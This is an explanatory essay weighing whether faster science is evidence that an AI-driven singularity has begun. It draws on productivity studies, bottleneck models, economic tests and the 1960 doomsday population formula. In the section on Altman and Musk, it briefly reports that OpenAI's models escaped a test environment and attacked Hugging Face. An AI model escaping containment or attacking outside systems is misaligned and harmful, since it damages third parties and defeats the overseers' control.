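Commits, or recorded changes to code, rose by as much as 180%, but the number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%. These figures slightly exaggerate the gap between commits and releases. The researchers did not estimate releases for the most autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves, according to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, a summary from MIT's business school. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%.

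Amdahl's law would give a 30% rise if writing code had been 23% of the work and had become instant. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ between what AI produces and the human effort needed at the next stage is 0.25, close to the pessimistic end of the table. They could judge quality only indirectly, so some of the extra code may have gone into better releases rather than more releases.

They also found a constraint after release. More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps did not rise. It is unclear from the data whether the extra apps were poor or customers hadn't found them yet.

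*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company, whose chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured as the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer got accepted. Ten months later, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as before. Some of that increase had other causes, and the main estimate of AI's own effect is a factor of 1.46.

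The company's developers together produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with comments from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by software rose from about 19% to 84%.

The company therefore got past its bottleneck mostly by automating it. Engineers did not undo a larger share of changes, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. However, He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects, as well as problems that appear only when someone has to maintain the code. Developers' output also rose unevenly, by 44% in newer codebases and by a statistically uncertain 12% in those from before 2022, where more of the work may be understanding existing code.

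### Could AI slow science?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think research could have the same problem as software. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), they write that scientists produce far more papers than they used to without making correspondingly more progress, which they call the production-progress paradox. Producing papers is therefore probably not what holds science back. They compare using AI to write more papers to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a tollbooth.

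Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people's ability to understand and absorb new work limits the speed of science. Each extra paper takes up reviewers' and readers' time. AI also makes it easier for scientists to use methods they don't understand. Kapoor and Narayanan have compiled reports of faulty machine learning affecting more than 600 papers. A typical mistake, called leakage, is to give a model information about the answers before testing it, which makes its predictions look better than they are.

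They also worry that good predictions could remove the pressure to find a better theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the center of the universe could make fairly accurate forecasts by adding more circles to their model. A neural network could have improved those forecasts without leading anyone to suspect that the Earth moved.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument shows how AI could slow science but doesn't establish that it has. The decline in progress they start from is disputed, and an AI system that finds errors or relevant papers would help ease the bottleneck they describe. Their argument is strongest in fields that reward publication and have no quick way to check results, and weak in formal mathematics, where a computer can reject a bad proof before anyone reads it.

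The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that adoption has its own speed limit. Factory owners took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Hospitals and other organizations where mistakes are dangerous are likely to be especially cautious about AI. This would slow AI's effect on medicine more than its effect on research, since a laboratory can try a new program without rebuilding anything.

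### Ways to wait less

Amdahl's law treats the slow share of the work as fixed, but researchers can reduce that share by redesigning a project, for example to run many experiments at once. Biologists can use CRISPR to switch off nearly every human gene in a single batch of cells, a different gene in each cell, and see which cells survive a drug. Testing 20,000 genes one at a time, at a week each, would take almost 400 years.

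Running experiments in parallel helps less when each one depends on the last. Suppose a chemist must find the right setting among a million, and each test shows whether the setting is too high or too low. If she halves the range each time, she needs 20 tests in a row. If she can run 999 tests at once, she needs only two rounds. She finishes ten times sooner but runs about 100 times as many tests. A rich laboratory can afford the extra tests, and cheap robots would make this approach more attractive, but the search still takes as long as two experiments.

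Choosing better experiments could matter even more. Paul and colleagues estimate that about 12% of drugs that enter human trials reach the market, and that two-thirds of those tested in the second phase fail there. If AI predictions doubled the success rate in that phase, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs, though each trial would take just as long. Such an improvement is plausible, since Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that a drug was 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence had linked its target to the disease.

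Researchers can sometimes replace a slow measurement with a faster one. In the 1990s American regulators began to accept a fall in the amount of virus in the blood as evidence that an HIV drug worked, so companies didn't have to wait to see whether patients lived longer. A sufficiently good simulation of the body could remove much more of the waiting. But a substitute measure can be badly wrong. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths. It took a slow trial in the late 1980s to show that patients taking either of two such drugs were more than twice as likely to die as those taking a placebo.

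Automation can shorten the gaps between experiments, but not the time a furnace takes to cool or a mouse takes to age. A robot that runs all 168 hours of the week can work about four times as long as a technician on a 40-hour week, and it can start each test as soon as the last one ends.

These methods can increase the number of discoveries per year much more than they shorten the time each one takes. Patients would benefit from either, but a feedback loop depends heavily on shortening that time, because researchers can't use a result until they have it.

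### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known estimate of how much AI could speed up science. He predicted that once AI systems were better than Nobel winners across most fields, biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl discuss the estimate in a chapter on AI in science and note that he also stresses bottlenecks.

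Amodei listed five things that could limit even a very intelligent system:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and hardware takes time to build.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists, for example, can't reason their way to measurements that no accelerator has made.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so no amount of intelligence can predict them far ahead.
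- **People.** Laws, clinical trials and habits all slow things down.
- **The laws of physics.** Nothing can travel faster than light.

He expected these limits to be strict at first and then loosen as AI found ways around them, though some would never disappear. He thought, for instance, that clinical trials are slow largely because many drugs barely work, and detecting a small effect takes a long trial with many patients. More effective drugs would need shorter trials. He also argued that a few discoveries, such as CRISPR and cheap genome sequencing, drive much of the progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could have made many of them years earlier.

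The example of the first CRISPR therapy showed that a tenfold speed-up would leave little time for trials in people, so Amodei's estimate is much easier to believe for laboratory discoveries than for treatments. Biologists might find new mechanisms ten times as often, but each resulting drug could still take most of a decade to reach patients, at least until the drugs were good enough to shorten the trials.

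### Is computing the bottleneck in AI research?

AI research avoids the delays of working with mice or patients, but it also depends on experiments. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train a model with it, which uses scarce chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, most of it on experiments and other work apart from the final training of released models. If a company had a hundred times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips, each researcher would have a hundredth as much computing for experiments.

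Cunningham and colleagues also list possible shortages of human judgment, computers to run the AI researchers, data, and computing power for the final training run.

Those who doubt that a shortage of chips would hold back AI researchers point out that researchers can test many ideas on small models and predict how they will work on larger ones. If a better algorithm halves the computing needed to train a given model, the same chips can also train twice as many. AI researchers could plan each run more carefully, catch bugs before it starts and stop it as soon as it looks likely to fail. Others reply that some methods work well on small models but fail on large ones, so the most important tests have to be large, and the largest models keep growing.

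The dispute again depends on σ, here between computing and research labor. If computing makes up half of research input and σ is 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would only double that input. Even a loop strong enough to accelerate at first would slow down as it approached that ceiling, because ideas would keep getting harder to find and research input could no longer grow fast enough to compensate. If σ is 0.9, the ceiling is 512 times the original input, which would hardly matter in the early years.

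In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate σ from how spending at leading AI companies responds to prices. If computing gets cheaper relative to researchers and a company then spends a larger share of its budget on computing, it is replacing researchers with computing, and σ is above 1. If it spends a smaller share, it needs both, and σ is below 1.

The result depended on how computing was measured. When it was measured in calculations, which have become much cheaper, computing and labor looked like good substitutes. When it was measured in experiments on models of the largest current size, the two looked like strong complements. The largest models have grown so quickly that one such experiment has become more expensive, even though each calculation costs less. The same increase in spending therefore looks like a response to falling prices under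 the first measure and to rising prices under the second.

Data from a few fast-growing companies probably can't settle which count is right. An AI company could learn more by randomly giving some research teams half their usual computing power and others twice as much, then comparing how many useful improvements each team found. It would also need to check whether improvements found on small models still worked on the largest ones.

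## Is faster science a sign that a singularity has begun?

Nobody has measured how much a shortage of computing limits AI research, so we can't yet tell from theory whether the loop between science and computing is accelerating. The five-step argument instead treats faster science as a sign that the loop has started. But faster science is a sign of an accelerating loop only if it is more likely when the loop is accelerating than when it isn't, and a strong sign only if it is much more likely.

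### Weighing a sign

Suppose, with purely illustrative probabilities, that someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the loop is accelerating, and then learns that science is making discoveries twice as fast as before. A doubling would be 90% likely if the loop were accelerating. It might still be 60% likely otherwise, because more researchers, better instruments or a one-off gain from AI could also cause it. Out of 100 cases, the loop is accelerating in 20, and the pace has doubled in 18 of those. The pace has also doubled in 48 of the 80 cases where the loop isn't accelerating. That makes 66 cases with a doubling, and the loop is accelerating in 18 of them, so learning of the doubling raises the chance from 20% to about 27%.

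| Observation | Likelihood if the loop is accelerating | Likelihood if it isn't | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pace of science has doubled | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| The pace has not doubled | 10% | 40% | 6% |
| Doublings keep getting shorter, with no growth in outside inputs | 70% | 5% | 78% |

The last observation is much better evidence because few other things would cause it. "Outside inputs" means money, people and equipment that the loop didn't produce. If a government doubles its research budget every few years, discoveries may come faster and faster without any feedback.

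Given these numbers, a failure to speed up is stronger evidence against the loop than a speed-up is for it. The older data on science show no clear acceleration, so they are evidence against a loop that was already strong in those decades, but not against one that began in 2025 or 2026.

A weak sign also barely changes how likely people think it is that a singularity has begun. Learning that science had doubled its pace would raise an estimate of 5% to about 7%, and one of 75% to about 82%. Several weak signs can add up, but only if they are independent. Five such signs, each as strong as the first, would raise 20% to about 66%. But if more papers, patents and proofs all result from one better language model, they are closer to a single sign.

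### How many doublings it takes

Random timing can make a few doublings look like acceleration. If doublings came at random intervals with no underlying trend, four in a row would each be quicker than the last about 4% of the time (one in 24). That is close to the 5% in the example, so a noisy record would need about four successively shorter doublings to provide evidence of acceleration. In the earlier example, where doubling times keep halving from ten years, the fourth doubling would end only 15 months before the formula reached infinity, so the evidence would arrive very late.

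*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes a test that uses all the data in between. It plots the speed of improvement against capability, both on logarithmic scales, and measures the slope over a moving window. If yearly progress doubles when capability doubles, the slope is 1 and growth is exponential. If yearly progress rises 2.8-fold instead, the slope is about 1.5 and growth is faster than exponential. The test also requires that physical limits, such as power and memory, not hold back progress during the period. It is hard to apply because it needs a measure of capability whose units mean the same thing at every level, and rescaling the benchmark could completely change the slope.

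Even a perfect measure would take time to give an answer. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate how much time in a simple model. Improvements arrive at random, and each multiplies technology by the same factor. Under steady exponential growth, they arrive at a constant average rate. Under accelerating growth, each one raises the rate of arrival by a fixed percentage. An observer who knows the starting rate and that percentage, and sees every improvement, must decide which kind of growth it is. To keep the chance of either mistake at 5%, she needs about

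3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

improvements, where ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the rate with each improvement. The formula is most accurate when ℓ is small.

For illustration, Li and colleagues set λ − β, which determines how quickly the loop accelerates, at 0.39. If each improvement adds 1% to technology, the observer needs about 130 of them. By then technology has grown less than fourfold, and about 60% of the expected time to infinity remains. If each improvement doubles technology, she needs about nine, by which point technology has grown roughly 500-fold and less than a tenth of the expected time remains. Frequent small improvements to AI software would therefore give a much earlier warning than rare scientific breakthroughs, even if both were accelerating equally.

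A real observer would need more data, because she wouldn't know the starting rate. If the acceleration could also be arbitrarily slight, no fixed number of improvements could rule it out. And nobody sees every improvement. Li and colleagues note that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for each human workday. But the company's computing power had also grown, and the figure measures the agents' activity rather than how much useful research they did.

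METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because of AI, comes closest to the strong sign in the table. But this is one increase at one company, and a one-off speed-up would look the same. The next few increases, and the time between them, would be much more informative.

### Vinge's symptoms

Vinge suggested several symptoms in 1993. He expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs until technology caused lasting unemployment. He expected ideas to spread ever faster, so that even the most radical soon became commonplace. He also thought other creative people would find, as science-fiction writers already had, that their most careful extrapolations led to a future they could not imagine.

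The faster spread of ideas is a weak sign, since the web and mobile phones would have caused it whether or not any loop was accelerating. Automation of skilled work is somewhat better evidence, but it would also happen if human researchers with growing budgets kept improving AI at a steady rate. The third symptom concerns what people expect, and many people could share a mistaken expectation.

Vinge also wrote that hardware levelling off in the early 2000s would count against him. Few other writers have named such a sign. Hardware didn't level off. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2012, according to the economist William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He thought individual chips might have improved more slowly in the last decade of that period, but that better software and machines working in parallel had made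 up for it in many uses. This supports Vinge only mildly, because hardware could have kept improving for other reasons.

Under Vinge's definition, which requires superhuman intelligence, faster science is even weaker evidence of a singularity, because the "glut of technical riches" he expected without such intelligence would also involve very fast science. If human researchers with excellent tools made a century of discoveries in a decade, Vinge would not have called it a singularity. Distinguishing a singularity from such a glut would require looking at who made the discoveries and whether people could have made them at all.

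In 2008 he returned to the subject in "Signs of the Singularity", an essay in *The Singularity* (Zorpette, Horgan and others, 2008), a special report by the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Despite its title, the essay is mostly about routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, people enhanced by computers, people enhanced by biology, the internet together with its users, and a worldwide network of tiny embedded processors. He thought that if the singularity came through the internet, people might still be arguing afterward about whether it had happened. A singularity that came through the embedded processors would be harder to deny, because everyday objects would behave so strangely.

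The closest thing to a measurable sign in the essay is an image borrowed from Robin Hanson, in which the tasks only people can do are land and the abilities of machines are rising water. The land was once a continent, but by the end of the twentieth century it had shrunk to an archipelago. One could track whether any tasks remain that only people can do. This would measure what machines can do but not whether their progress speeds up further progress, because machines improving at a steady rate would eventually take over every task too.

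The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, dismissed the singularity as a dramatic story built on exponential trends. Vinge agreed that using trends for outright forecasts was "asking for embarrassment", though he thought the hardware trend at least made a singularity possible. In the same issue, the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted "a period, not an event", with machines improving gradually from one generation to the next. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw no reason to believe in a singularity, and pointed out that people had once pictured domed cities and jet-pack commuting just as vividly.

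Vinge expected a much more sudden change than Brooks did. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes a passage in which Vinge imagines researchers trying variations on a theory until one experiment works and transforms the world "in just a matter of hours". There would then be no early sign in science as a whole, because no journal could review a paper in that time.

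By 2010 Vinge thought the run-up to a singularity was easier to study than its aftermath. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) wrote that perhaps the starkest evidence of progress in AI was the way computer-run models and statistical methods had taken over the sciences. This supports the first step of the argument, that computers help research, but he didn't say it showed that a singularity had started.

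### Nordhaus's economic tests

Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in economic data. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily information can replace other inputs, such as labor and materials. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, businesses rely more and more on fast-improving computers, and economic growth accelerates even though the computers improve at a constant rate. He simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital whose productivity rises by 10% a year. Growth starts at an ordinary rate and becomes extremely fast after about 70 years.

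He then derived seven tests from the theory and applied them to American data.

| Question | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do products with fast-falling prices take a growing share of spending? | On the whole no, 1929–2012 | Negative |
| Is productivity growth rising? | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014 and drifted down slightly | Negative |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes, by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
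| Are capital goods getting cheaper ever faster, relative to wages? | No, by 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% afterward | Negative |
| Is capital growing much faster than output? | No, slightly slower | Negative |
| Is information capital a growing share of all capital? | Yes for software and other intellectual property, but computing equipment's share fell after 1990 | Positive |
| Are wages growing faster? | No, by 2.0% a year in the 1990s and 1.1% afterward | Negative |

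Nordhaus defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year. In his simulation, growth passes that level at about the time capital's share of income reaches 80%. The share was around 40% when he wrote, so at half a percentage point a year it would reach 80% in about 2100. The other test with a positive result implied a wait of more than a century. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also reports a wait of at least 100 years, citing the peer-reviewed 2021 version of his study.

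These tests are better designed than a simple search for faster growth. Rising productivity growth is the central prediction, but Nordhaus recognized that it would be weak evidence because it could have other causes. He considered the two tests based on shares the most useful. They compare sums of money, so they largely avoid the difficulty of measuring how much better a new computer is than an old one.

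Both of those tests came out positive. Nobody fully understands why capital's share of income has risen, so Nordhaus did not conclude that computers were responsible. Part of the increase may come from housing. The negative results also look damaging to the case that a singularity has begun. In his blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson emphasizes that four of the six production tests had the opposite sign from the prediction.

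The estimated dates are much less reliable than the signs. Nordhaus extended the trends in a straight line, but the theory he was testing predicts that they will bend upward, so his dates would be too late if the theory were right. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant accepted some of the tests as evidence against an early singularity and put the chance of one by 2100 below 50% on economic grounds alone. He still thought there was a meaningful chance of one soon, and he doubted some details of the model, such as its very high share of information capital.

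The tests would also be slow to detect the loop that people now worry about most. Their data cover the whole American economy and end between 2012 and 2014. If AI research began to accelerate inside a few companies, national wages and the share of information capital might hardly change for years. New tests could rule out an economic singularity that was well under way, but not the early months of one in software.

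### Those who say it has begun

Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". As evidence, he reported that scientists had told him AI made them two or three times as productive. He also argued that existing tools would help people find new scientific ideas and build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He saw a second feedback loop in useful AI attracting investment in more data centers, and he expected robots that build other robots to add a third.

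Altman acknowledged that this was different from an AI system rewriting its own code unaided. "Larval" seems a fair description of a loop in which people still do much of the work. But as the discussion of feedback showed, a loop can exist for decades without accelerating, so a larval one may never develop further. The reports from scientists don't help much either, because a tool that tripled everyone's productivity once would produce the same reports, and the essay doesn't say how anyone measured the gain.

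Altman also described progress as a smooth exponential curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This describes exponential growth well, but it is a weak reason to say that a singularity has started, because every year on such a curve, including 1926, looks like the beginning of the steep part. If the singularity happens "bit by bit", as he wrote, no observation marks its start.

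Sam Altman's claim became stronger in July 2026, when he told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X, in reply to a post about recent AI advances, one of which was an incident where OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune report, quotes both men and one critic, Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group.

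Jackson thought a singularity would require AI to escape human control, set its own goals and sustain itself. The models had escaped, but they were still trying to complete a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. His objection is reasonable on his own definition, but it doesn't address Altman's, which allows people to remain in charge while life goes on much as before.

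None of the three addressed whether AI improvements were coming at ever shorter intervals. The Hugging Face attack shows that the models were capable and poorly contained, which could be true whether or not the loop was accelerating. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that, on Altman's gradual account, people could treat each new ability as another sign that the transformation had arrived. That makes the account hard to test, because neither a strong new model nor a quiet year is evidence for it if the first would be taken as confirmation and the second as part of the smooth curve.

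Altman and Musk also run companies that sell AI and need investors to fund it. They may well know about unreleased models, which would be a reason to take them more seriously. They could best use that knowledge by publishing how quickly successive models improve research and how much computing each gain required.

### Would faster science come first?

The argument is also that faster science is the *first* sign of a singularity. Whether it comes first depends on which loop accelerates.

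If the main feedback loop runs through science as a whole, with better materials and chips leading to better computers, then faster science should appear early. Each round would take years, so other fields would have time to benefit and people would have time to notice. But most of the steps in that loop are slow, and it shows less evidence of acceleration than the other loops.

A feedback loop through AI software could speed up AI research before it speeds up most other sciences. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them. It predicts that they will take over most AI research and development within a few years, and says that years of AI progress could then happen in months or less. Most other sciences couldn't respond that quickly. A biologist who received a far better model would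 still be waiting for the results of her first long experiment when the next two or three models arrived. Citation studies and economic statistics would take even longer to show a change.

AI researchers who have thought about warning signs also mostly look for them within AI development. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers said what would change their minds. Coding ability came up most often, in eight cases, and one participant wanted to see AI write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. Several mentioned METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Three cases concerned the productivity of AI researchers, with one proposing a tenfold gain as the threshold. These signs would appear before science in general sped up, though better coding alone could also occur with a feedback loop that fades.

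Two interviewees suggested that another milestone would be a company keeping its best models for its own research. This could hide the acceleration just as it became important. Outsiders might see fewer releases and conclude that progress had slowed, while the company's researchers were using models several generations ahead of anything on sale.

Mathematics is a partial exception to this order of events. Because computers can check proofs quickly and cheaply, it appears to have sped up in 2026, before anyone had fully automated AI research, and it would probably speed up even if AI improved only slowly from now on. So although a burst of new theorems is a good early sign that AI has become useful for research, it is weak evidence that AI is improving itself.

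Faster science could therefore come early in a slow loop, late in a fast one, or in a single field without the loop accelerating.

### The equation that ended on 13 November 2026

A quantity can accelerate for centuries, for the reason its observers give, and still never reach a singularity. The best example is a formula that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted to the history of the world's population. They collected 24 estimates covering about 2,000 years. In their model, a larger population communicates and cooperates better, so it grows at a higher percentage rate. As Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes it, the model is

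d*N*/d*t* = *a* · *N*^(1+*k*),

where *N* is the population and *a* and *k* are constants. The best value of *k* was about 1, which means that when the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too. The solution they fitted was

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99.

The denominator reaches zero at *t* = 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster and his students warned that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. Some commentators took the paper as a joke about fears of overpopulation.

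The formula predicted world population well for decades. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s it was closer than many demographers' projections. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The table compares the formula's predictions with rounded estimates of the actual population.

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Growth by the formula | Actual growth |
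|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7% a year | 2.1% a year |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% | 1.0% |

The population fell below the curve in the mid-1990s. Birth rates had been dropping, and the global rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. When the date arrived, the population was about 8.3 billion and growing by less than 1% a year.

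The formula's long success was partly luck, because the population started above the curve and took time to fall below it. But the formula also had some justification, since population growth had accelerated and Kremer's loop between population and technology is a reasonable explanation. The loop failed at one link, family size, and no one could have predicted that from 2,000 years of population figures.

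Changing the date of the singularity wouldn't fix the problem. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a version of the equation with a singularity around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well. Its author thinks the model's main flaw is that it has no limit on resources, but resources had not run out when growth slowed.

The table also shows that growth rates revealed the formula's failure long before the population fell behind its predictions. Actual growth dropped below the formula's rate during the 1970s. When Umpleby wrote in 1987, the formula required growth of 2.5% a year, but the population was growing by about 1.8%. The growth rate had peaked some twenty years earlier, yet anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the singularity was slightly ahead of schedule.
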